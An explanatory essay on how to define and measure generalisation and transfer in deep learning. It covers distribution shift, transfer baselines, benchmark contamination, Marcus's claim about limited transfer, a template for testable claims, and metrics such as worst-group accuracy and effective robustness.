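# How to measure transfer and generalisation in deep learning systems so that claims about them can be compared

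## What transfer and generalisation mean

Deep learning trains a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple numerical units, to perform a task by learning from examples. *Generalisation* is performance on examples that were not in the training data. *Transfer* is the effect of training on one task, the *source task*, on learning or performance in another, the *target task*. Neither term has a fixed test, and writers often use one when they mean the other. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "has limited capacity for transfer". Readers could agree or disagree with this claim while thinking of different experiments.

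### Training, testing and the generalisation gap

A network's output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind of training, the network receives an input, and an algorithm compares the output with the right answer (the label) and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, a network that at first did no better than chance at telling cats from dogs can sort its training pictures well.

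That alone proves little. A program that simply stored every training picture with its label would make no mistakes on them either, and would still have to guess at a new one. Researchers therefore set some data aside before training starts. Suppose someone has 10,000 labelled photographs, holds out 2,000 at random as a test set, and trains on the other 8,000. The finished network gets 99% of the training photographs right and 94% of the held-out ones. The difference, five percentage points, is the generalisation gap. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the idea in terms of loss, a number that is larger the worse the answer:

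gap = R[f] − R_S[f]

Here R[f] is the average loss of the network f on fresh examples from the population, and R_S[f] is its average loss on the training sample S. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the example gives 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05.

A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that tosses a coin for every picture is wrong half the time on both sets, so its gap is zero. The 94% is also an estimate from only 2,000 test photographs, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. That margin holds only if nobody used the test set to choose the network. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how this usually goes wrong: a researcher sees the test score, has a better idea, builds a second network and scores it on the same photographs. The second design then depends partly on the test set, so its score may be too high.

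### When the test data come from somewhere else

The held-out photographs came from the same population as the training photographs. This population is the *training distribution*. Test data from it are *in-distribution*, and test data from any other population are *out-of-distribution*. The difference between the training distribution and the test distribution is *distribution shift*.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, reports that a random split was the normal test in language processing for decades. Scores on such splits rose quickly. On GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, they rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding that systems with excellent scores failed on text of a different genre, longer sentences, or examples chosen so that a shortcut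 would fail.

The standard kinds of shift differ in what stays fixed. Write x for the input and y for the label.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule relating inputs to labels, p(y|x), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them, which look different but have the same labels.

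In *label shift*, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of pneumonia, which becomes more common in the flu season although its symptoms stay much the same. Hypothetically, suppose 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients have a cough with fever. If 5% of all patients have pneumonia, a patient with those symptoms has about a 30% probability of having it. If 20% of all patients have pneumonia, that probability rises to 67%. A model trained on summer patients, when pneumonia is less common, would therefore give probabilities that are much too low in January.

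In *concept shift*, the rule that assigns labels changes, so the same input should get a different label. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The example comes from Hupkes and colleagues, who confusingly call this "label shift", so anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

In practice, distribution shift can be hard to detect from the data a team has collected. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. A random held-out split would have shown the same near-perfect accuracy, and the shift would have appeared only when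 the test was used on real patients.

No method can handle every shift. If the label for cat pictures changed from "cat" to "dog" and the pictures stayed the same, a system could not detect the change from the pictures alone. Anyone who claims that a system is "robust" therefore needs to specify which shifts it is robust to.

### Three abilities that share two words

The cat-and-dog network can succeed or fail at three separate things. It can correctly label new photographs from the same source, which is in-distribution generalisation. It can keep its accuracy on cartoons without further training, which is out-of-distribution generalisation. Its training can also help it learn a different task, such as telling wolves from foxes, and only this third case is transfer.

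Transfer also needs a different kind of measurement, because it is the difference between a run with earlier training and a run without it. Suppose a network already trained on cats and dogs is then trained on 200 labelled photographs of wolves and foxes and reaches 88% accuracy. An identical network without the earlier training, called the *baseline*, reaches 70% on the same photographs, so the transfer is 18 points. If another design reaches 90% with the earlier training and 89% without it, its transfer is only 1 point, even though its score is higher.

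In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) make the general point that accuracy alone does not show why one learner beats another. Its built-in assumptions may suit the problem better, or it may make better use of the target data or of data from elsewhere. They propose comparing each learner's performance with and without the extra data.

A network can also have one of these abilities without the other on the same material. It may do poorly on cartoons straight away but still learn them much faster than a fresh network once it has a few hundred labelled examples. Whether it transfers to cartoons therefore depends on whether transfer means immediate performance or faster learning. *Contextures* (2025) notes that research on out-of-distribution generalisation includes both work on moving a model to a new domain and work on preserving its performance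 under shift.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Transfer is harder to define for language models because their source task is so broad. In *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, the network typically learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, using an enormous collection of documents. Nobody has to label the data because the correct answers are already in the text. Almost everything people later do with the model is a target task, and what "transfer" means depends on how they get the model to do it.

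*Fine-tuning* continues training the model's weights on examples of the target task. Transfer is still measured by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same network trained from scratch on the same target examples. Pretraining may be decisive with two hundred examples, but with ten million the network trained from scratch may catch up, and the measured transfer shrinks although the pretrained model is the same. A system's *adaptation budget* is the target examples, attempts, actions or computation it may use before it is scored, and a transfer figure is hard to interpret without it. Hupkes and colleagues add that researchers usually score fine-tuned models on a random split of the target data. Such a test can show that pretraining helped, but not whether the result survives a shift within the target task.

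*Few-shot prompting* does not change the model's weights. The user puts a handful of worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model continues from there. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguished this from *one-shot* use, with a single example, and *zero-shot* use, with only a description of the task. An untrained network is no longer a useful baseline, because it produces noise when given five examples in a prompt. Nearly the whole score is therefore a benefit of pretraining, and the dispute is over what kind of benefit. The model might work out a new task from the examples, or the examples might only indicate which of many tasks, already practised in pretraining, the user wants. Five English words with their French translations, for instance, are too few to teach anyone French. *The Prompt Report*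 (2024), a survey of prompting methods, points out that the GPT-3 paper deliberately chose terms that stay neutral between these two readings. Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score shows what the examples added, not what pretraining added.

In zero-shot use, the model receives no target examples. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, widened it to cover whole datasets the model had not trained on. The same paper notes that on some of these datasets the score reflects robustness to distribution shift more than the ability to perform a new task. If the pretraining data already contained many examples of the target task in the same form, a zero-shot score measures something close to ordinary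 in-distribution generalisation.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

An older way to describe generalisation distinguishes interpolation, which is predicting between known examples, from extrapolation, which is predicting beyond them. Marcus used these terms and held that neural networks need test data similar enough to their training data for interpolation to work. The distinction is clear with a single input, such as floor area. A model that learned house prices from homes of 50 to 200 square metres interpolates when it predicts the price of a 120-square-metre home and extrapolates when it predicts the price of a 400-square-metre one.

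With many inputs, "between" needs a definition, and the usual choice is the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d increases, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and there the threshold is a number with 116 digits.

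*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that high-dimensional shapes hold most of their volume near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume. Almost every new point therefore lies near the edge, in a direction that no combination of training points covers.

The same happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained network's 512-dimensional internal representation of photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and kept a random selection of the dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. On this definition, even an ordinary random held-out test is extrapolation, and networks routinely pass such tests.

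Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the measurement used the wrong coordinates. For example, one number is enough to locate a point along a curve drawn in two dimensions, and a point that lies between two others along the curve is off the straight segment that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to compress the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 dimensions to eight or even four, which was enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull.

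So whether the same network interpolates or extrapolates depends on the coordinates the analyst picks. The two sides agree that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the network gets the answer right. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better. Those experiments used small networks and two simple image collections, so the finding may not carry over to large language models. Still, it suggests asking how far a test lies from the training data instead of whether it counts as interpolation or extrapolation.

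### Familiar and unfamiliar input for a language model

Distance from the training data is easiest to judge when those data are narrow and known. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches and paintings were a fair out-of-distribution test for networks trained on it. CLIP did very well on such pictures, but it had been trained on a vast number of images from the web. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined a public collection of 200 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP models, and found that at least 7.9% of them, some 16 million, were sketches, paintings and similar renditions. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the training data, and CLIP's performance held up. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, its performance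 on renditions fell noticeably, which shows that much of its apparent robustness to new styles came from having trained on those styles.

The same problem is harder to filter out in text. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data, and with text it is unclear what should count as a close copy. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for passages that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one such passage for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. A test item is hardly new to a model that has solved the same exercise under another description, even if the model has not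 seen the item itself.

Researchers have no settled way to decide even whether an exact string of words was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had survived in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others, such as counting sequences, were predictable. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%, but the researchers found no single length of overlap that works as a definition of "in the training data".

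Test data can also be compared with more than one training distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that a modern model is trained in stages, each with its own data: pretraining, then fine-tuning on instructions with example answers, then further training on, for example, people's preferences between answers. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the instruction data, so a model may mishandle it despite having the relevant knowledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also counts the test's prompt format and scoring rule as part of the distribution, so either can shift while the subject matter stays familiar.

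Researchers sometimes have to create a clear boundary between inputs that are familiar to a model and inputs that are not. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. A model trained from scratch on this corpus has seen essentially no typos, so the researchers could control the size of the shift by choosing what percentage of words to misspell. A model trained on web text would already have seen typos like these.

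## Turning a verbal claim about transfer into one that can be tested

### Marcus's claim and its evidence

In January 2018, Marcus listed ten challenges for "current deep learning systems". The second was headed "Deep learning thus far is shallow and has limited capacity for transfer". Marcus argued that "deep" refers only to a network's many layers, and that such a network may still lack concepts as simple as "ball" or "opponent". One example was a DeepMind system that had learned to play Atari video games, including Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a popular video, the system realised after 240 minutes of training that the best method was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that it did not understand what a tunnel or a wall was and had only learned what to do in particular situations. The main evidence came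 from two experiments in which researchers changed the situation slightly.

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained DeepMind's A3C on 200,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, then tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. A3C averaged 0.6 points when the paddle was a few pixels higher and 9.6 when there was a wall in the middle of the screen. The researchers' own system, also called Schema Networks, averaged 41.4 and 35.2.

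A3C clearly played the changed games badly, but readers can't tell how far its score fell because Kansky and colleagues gave no score for it on ordinary Breakout. The scores are also noisy. They come from the two best of five training runs, and the standard deviation for the raised paddle was 20 points. Comparing A3C with Schema Networks is also difficult because Schema Networks received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. When A3C received similar information along with the image, it averaged 11.1 with the raised paddle and 8.0 with the wall.

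The other experiment, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), tested reading comprehension on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Jia and Liang added a distractor to the end of each paragraph. This was a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, one system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the paragraph gained a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, fell from 75% to 36%.

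The 36% is a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried up to five distractors for each question and kept the one that produced the system's worst answer. With one distractor picked at random, the sixteen systems averaged about 47%. People's scores also fell under the worst-case rule, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mostly because several attempts give more chances for an ordinary slip. With one random distractor, they scored 89.2%. On this test, at least, the weakness was not limited to deep learning. One of the sixteen systems was a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method than a neural network, and it kept 46% of its original score, compared with 48% for the average system.

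Both experiments measured out-of-distribution generalisation rather than transfer, because neither had a baseline without the earlier training. Lecture slides from Arizona State University (2022) make the same distinction. According to the slides, some networks, especially for images, do show transfer after further training in a new domain, but this is not what Marcus meant.

Kansky and colleagues came closer to measuring transfer in a separate experiment. They trained a Progressive Network, a version of A3C built to reuse earlier learning, on ordinary Breakout and then for 45,000 frames on the version with the wall. It learned the new version slowly. But they compared it with Schema Networks, not with a network without the earlier training, so the result does not show how much that training helped.

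### Details missing from the claim

To test Marcus's claim, a researcher has to supply several details, starting with the system. "Deep learning" covers a great many networks, and the two experiments tested only a handful. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist for papers on language models. It separates the claim that at least one model behaved in some way at one time from any claim that the behaviour is general, and it counts attributing a capacity or trait to models as a general claim. By that standard, Marcus makes a general claim when he attributes "limited capacity for transfer" to deep learning, while A3C's poor play is a fact about one system.

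The heading also lacks a word such as "all", "most" or "some", which makes it what linguists call a generic. *Generics in science communication*, a study of how people read conclusions from psychology and biomedicine, found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes a similar claim, that deep learning systems "often cannot" learn the abstract concepts they would need for transfer. "Often" narrows the claim a little but doesn't give a proportion to check.

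The source task, the target task and the distance between them matter just as much. Marcus called the changes to Breakout minor. They are minor to a person, who sees the same game with the paddle slightly higher, but the strategy A3C had learned no longer worked. The SQuAD results show how much scores depend on the choice of test. Four of the systems Jia and Liang tested averaged 76% on the original questions, 43% with a random distractor and 31% with the worst of up to five. When a search program chose ten words, grammatical or not, to mislead each system, the average was below 7%.

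The adaptation budget can reverse a result. Jia and Liang retrained one system, BiDAF, on a version of SQuAD with distractors added, and its worst-case score rose from 35% to 70%. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39%, hardly better than the original system's 34%.

The claim also needs a baseline and a threshold. The natural baseline for the sixteen reading systems is their own scores on unaltered questions, but A3C has no natural baseline. The word "limited" sets no threshold, and because every learner's capacity for transfer is limited, including a person's, no result could show the claim to be false. Readers tend to supply their own threshold. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, a blog post from March 2018, summarised Marcus as holding that deep learning "breaks" when a task changes "even in minor ways",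 which is a much stronger claim.

Finally, "thus far" can describe the systems of January 2018 or hint at what later ones will do. The list of challenges for "current" systems suggests a description, which later systems could not refute. But Marcus also wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The paper argues that deep learning has no general solution to the problem of generalising outside the training data, and that artificial general intelligence will therefore need other kinds of methods, which is a prediction about deep learning itself. Marcus later wrote in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus, that this criticism of deep learning had "lasting predictive value". Anyone who scores the claim against newer systems is testing the prediction and should say so.

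### Disagreement among experts

Vague terms also affect the wider dispute about deep learning. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts from machine learning and other parts of computer science, cognitive psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. Cremer asked them what might stop deep learning from producing AI that matches average adults in the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They named 40 limitations.

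Cremer then identified five issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support their opposite conclusions: abstraction, generalisation, explanatory and causal models, whether planning would emerge from training, and whether a system has to learn by intervening in the world. On generalisation, optimists were impressed by the performance of trained networks on test data, while pessimists counted generalising among the skills still missing. Both could be right if the optimists meant generalising to held-out data from the training distribution and the pessimists meant generalising to something further from it.

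Cremer noticed that the experts might be using key terms, including "generalisation", in different ways. They also disagreed about what counts as deep learning. The study cannot show how common each view was, because Cremer chose the experts for variety rather than representativeness.

Cremer proposed that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if deep learning solved them, and that optimists then try to solve them. This would require pessimists to commit to a target in advance. The two sides would also need to agree on the budget and the passing score, or they could still argue about the result. Once a task is public, developers can train for it specifically, as the retrained BiDAF shows. The pessimist should therefore keep back a variant for a second test, much as Jia and Liang did when they moved the distractor.

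### A template for a testable claim

The missing details fit into one sentence:

*System S, trained on A, with budget n, reaches at least x% of reference R on target B at distance d.*

S is a named version of a system, or a stated group of systems. A is everything it was trained on before the target task. The adaptation budget n might be 200 examples or ten attempts. R is the score that counts as 100%. It could be the system's own score on data like A, the score of the same network without training on A, or people's score on B. The distance d is a measurement of how B differs from A, or a description if no measurement is available. Someone who doubts that the system transfers well can use the same sentence with "less than" in place of "at least".

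Here is the template filled in for BiDAF with Jia and Liang's scores:

| Training data (A) | Target (B) | Reference (R) | Score as a share of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Worst of up to five distractors | BiDAF on unaltered questions | 45% |
| SQuAD | One random distractor | BiDAF on unaltered questions | 61% |
| SQuAD | Worst of up to five distractors | People on the same questions | 43% |
| SQuAD with distractors added | Worst of up to five distractors | Retrained BiDAF on unaltered questions | 94% |
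| SQuAD with distractors added | The same, but at the start of the paragraph and with new fake answers | Retrained BiDAF on unaltered questions | 52% |

If x is 50, BiDAF without the extra training fails with the worst distractor and passes with a random one. If x is 80, it passes only with the extra training, and only on the kind of distractor it trained on. The extra training sentences could count as part of the budget n, because they prepared BiDAF for the target, or as part of A, because BiDAF trained on everything together from the start. If they count as part of A, the 94% is close to ordinary in-distribution generalisation. Either choice is reasonable if the claim states it.

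With the raised paddle, A3C scored about 1% of what Schema Networks scored, which is the only reference available. A percentage of A3C's own score on ordinary Breakout would be more useful, but that score is not available.

### Three versions of Marcus's claim

With the template, Marcus's sentence can become at least three different claims. The numbers below are illustrations, since Marcus gave none.

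*Without further training, a deep network from 2018 scores less than 80% of its in-distribution score when the test data differ in one way that leaves the rules of the task unchanged.* The Breakout and SQuAD experiments address this version of the claim, which is about fragility. If it covers every network from that year, a single network that stays at 80% or above on a list of changes agreed in advance would refute it. If it covers most networks, refuting it takes a representative sample in which at least half stay at 80% or above.

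*After training on task A, a deep network still needs more than half as many examples to learn task B as it would from scratch.* This is a claim about transfer, so the baseline is the same network trained only on B. Suppose that baseline needs 10,000 examples to reach 90% accuracy on B. If the network trained first on A reaches 90% with 5,000 or fewer, the claim is false for that pair of tasks, even if the network did no better than chance on B before training on any B examples.

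*Within ten years of January 2018, no system built from deep learning alone will reach 80% of average human performance on unfamiliar tasks when it gets as many attempts as people do.* One system that succeeded before the deadline would refute this forecast, but a failure in 2018 could not confirm it. Both sides would first have to agree on how to choose the unfamiliar tasks and whether a network that can write and run ordinary programs still counts as deep learning alone. Marcus argued that deep learning needs other techniques to supplement it, so a success by a network that used such programs might support his argument.

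The same network can support one of these claims and refute another. For example, a Breakout agent might lose nearly all its points when the paddle was moved, but relearn the game in a tenth of the usual time. The lost points would fit the claim about fragility and the fast relearning would refute the one about saved examples, but neither result would settle the forecast.

### The GenBench taxonomy as a checklist

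A claim can fill every slot in the template and still rest on a badly chosen test. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes and colleagues, 2023) presents GenBench, a taxonomy for describing tests of generalisation in language processing, and uses it to classify more than 700 experiments. The taxonomy has five axes, and each can be treated as a question to answer before running a test.

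- *Why run it?* The motivation may be practical (will the system work where people want to use it?), cognitive (does it generalise as people do?), intrinsic (did it learn the intended task?) or about fairness (does it work for different groups of people?). The answer affects the reference R. A cognitive question calls for human scores, and a fairness question for the score of the worst-served group. In the preprint's review of 619 experiments, more than 20% of the practically motivated ones used artificially split or wholly generated data, which may be a poor guide to practical use.
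- *What kind of generalisation?* The six types are new combinations of known parts (compositional), new grammatical forms (structural), new tasks, new languages, new domains such as a different genre of text, and robustness to accidental patterns in the training data.
- *What changes between the two sets of data?* The inputs may change (covariate shift), or the rule that assigns labels (concept shift), or both (full shift). A test may also combine several shifts. The category to avoid is "assumed shift", in which researchers take it for granted that the test data differ from the training data and do not check. It became more common over the five years before the review, probably because training collections had become huge and were often unpublished.
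- *Where does the difference come from?* Researchers can use two collections that differ naturally, split one collection artificially (for example, by keeping all the long sentences for the test), generate one side, or generate both. Generated data give them more control, but Hupkes and colleagues found very few studies that checked whether results on generated data predict results on natural data.
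- *At which stage does it occur?* The shift may lie between training and test data, within fine-tuning, between pretraining and fine-tuning, between pretraining and the test, or at several of these points. Researchers also need to decide whether they are testing one finished model or the training method behind it. Marcus's claim is about a method, so a fair test needs more than one model.

By these criteria, Jia and Liang's experiment was an intrinsic test of robustness. The training data were natural, the test data contained generated distractors, and the shift between the two was a covariate shift.

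Hupkes and colleagues also provide an "evaluation card" on which researchers can mark these answers. Its axes record categories rather than amounts, so a test that moves from newspapers to magazines could get the same card as one that moves from newspapers to medical records, although the second move is probably much larger. The card also has no place for the adaptation budget, the reference or the passing score, so a paper that includes the card still needs to state those separately.

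### Choosing a metric

The right metric depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Metric |
|---|---|
| A system stays accurate when the data change | The drop from in-distribution accuracy, and effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data above what in-distribution accuracy predicts) |
| A test is unlike anything in the training data | The distance between the test and training data, with a search for contamination |
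| Earlier training helps with a particular new task | The gain over the same network without that training, or effective data transferred (the amount of target data that pretraining saves) |
| Training in one domain also helps in others | The Transferability Index (the average relative gain in other domains divided by the average relative gain in the trained domain) |
| A system learns unfamiliar tasks quickly | The score within a fixed adaptation budget, compared with people's scores on the same budget |
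| Later systems will, or will not, pass a threshold | The score by a stated date, on tasks and with a budget fixed in advance |

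## Measuring how much performance falls on shifted data

To test whether a system stays accurate when the data change, researchers need its accuracy on in-distribution test data, a, and its accuracy on shifted data, s. There are three common ways to express the difference:

- The *absolute drop* is a − s, in percentage points.
- The *relative drop* is (a − s)/a, the share of its original accuracy that the system loses.
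- The *relative rise in error* is (a − s)/(100 − a), the increase in mistakes as a share of the original mistakes.

These can rank the same two systems differently, as two invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 80% | 52% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 11% | 13% |
| Relative rise in error | 100% | 20% |

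B looks more robust by the absolute drop and the rise in error, and A looks more robust by the relative drop. A is also more accurate on the shifted data. The right measure depends on what the result is for. The rise in error matters to someone who has to correct the mistakes, because A now makes twice as many. The relative drop suits a claim about the share of the original score that a model loses, but it treats 0% as the bottom of the scale. If B's task has two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%, so B has lost eight of its ten points above chance.

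The same disagreement between measures appears with real models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of an older random-features method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The network lost far fewer points, but its error rate nearly tripled, while the older method's error rate less than doubled.

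### Average and worst-group accuracy

All three measures usually start from averages, which can hide poor performance on a group of cases. Suppose a model that detects skin disease in photographs is right for 95% of 900 patients with light skin and 55% of 100 patients with dark skin. Its average accuracy is 91%, but its *worst-group accuracy* is 55%. One common cause of such gaps is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label on average without causing it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists known examples, including image backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb.

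If patients with dark skin became half of the total and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the average would fall to 75%. No mix of the two groups could push it below 55%. The average is therefore the better measure when the mix will stay the same and all mistakes are equally serious. Worst-group accuracy is better when the mix may change or when the system has to work for every group. For example, in FMoW-WILDS, a test of satellite-image classifiers, models are trained on images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored on the region where they do worst.

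Worst-group accuracy is a noisier measure. With 100 patients, the 55% has a margin of about ten points either way, and among many small groups the lowest score will partly reflect bad luck. Researchers also need to know which groups to compare. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) address differences that nobody recorded or that a model's representation of a text leaves out. They bound the model's worst-case loss, and the bound grows with the influence the missing variables could have. Analysts cannot estimate that influence from the data, so they have to assume a plausible range for it.

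### The re-collected ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues built their new test sets to find out whether reusing the same images for about ten years had inflated scores. For ImageNet, they repeated the original procedure by taking photographs from Flickr, mostly from the same period, and paying online workers to check them under the original instructions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test, and the best one's score fell from 83% to 72%.

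Recht and colleagues split the difference in loss into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations behind them. The last bracket is sampling error. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin is at most one point either way, so chance could not explain the drop. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models on the old test set. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they came after more tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

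That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected. People score about the same on both sets, so the new images were harder mainly for the classifiers. On a more lenient measure, which accepts the right label anywhere in a model's top five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field, even though the researchers had tried to avoid any shift.

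### Effective robustness

The drop on ImageNetV2 was so regular that a model's score on the old test almost determined its score on the new one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this regularity to separate robustness from general accuracy. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted data, but only because it started much higher. Their measure, *effective robustness*, is accuracy on shifted data above what in-distribution accuracy predicts. The calculation has four steps:

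1. Take many baseline models that had the same training data and no special treatment for robustness. Taori and colleagues used 78 ImageNet classifiers.
2. Measure each model on both tests and convert the accuracies, written as fractions, to logits: logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).
3. Fit a straight line to the converted scores, with slope w and intercept b. The predicted accuracy on shifted data for a model with in-distribution accuracy x is then β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit converts a logit back to an accuracy.
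4. Subtract the prediction from the new model's actual accuracy on the shifted data: ρ = s − β(a).

The conversion is necessary because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the unconverted CIFAR-10 scores: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7. For a model that scores 40% on the old test, this line predicts −5% on the new one. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so a line fitted on that scale cannot predict an impossible accuracy. Some researchers instead use the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and gives similar results.

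Two of Recht and colleagues' classifiers are enough to fit a rough line for ImageNetV2. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and PNASNet's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the logit scale, the line through these two points has slope w = 0.91 and intercept b = −0.48. It predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 66.5% for a third network, ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%.

Suppose the two models from Taori and colleagues' example had been tested on ImageNetV2. For the first, logit(0.80) is 1.39, and the line gives 0.91 × 1.39 − 0.48 = 0.78, which converts back to 68.6%. The model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is 6.4 points. For the second, the line predicts 82.0%. The model scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −6.0 points. This prediction is less certain because no classifier used to fit the line came close to 90% on the original test set.

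High effective robustness does not always mean that a model is useful. An intervention can lower a model's accuracy on both tests and still move it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much the intervention changes the model's accuracy on shifted data. One of their tests used video frames that people can barely tell apart. Networks trained to resist deliberate tampering with images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy between frames, but on average ordinary networks were still more accurate on the difficult frames.

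### Where the line holds

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used some method meant to make them robust. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, which use new photographs rather than altered ones. Resistance to artificial noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2. Some models trained on much more data rose one or two points above the line, but one trained on 300 times the usual amount fell slightly below it.

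*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of shift. R², which measures how well a line fits and equals 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the number of examples from the same source usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks, so a large drop on those tests was not evidence of a weakness specific to deep learning.

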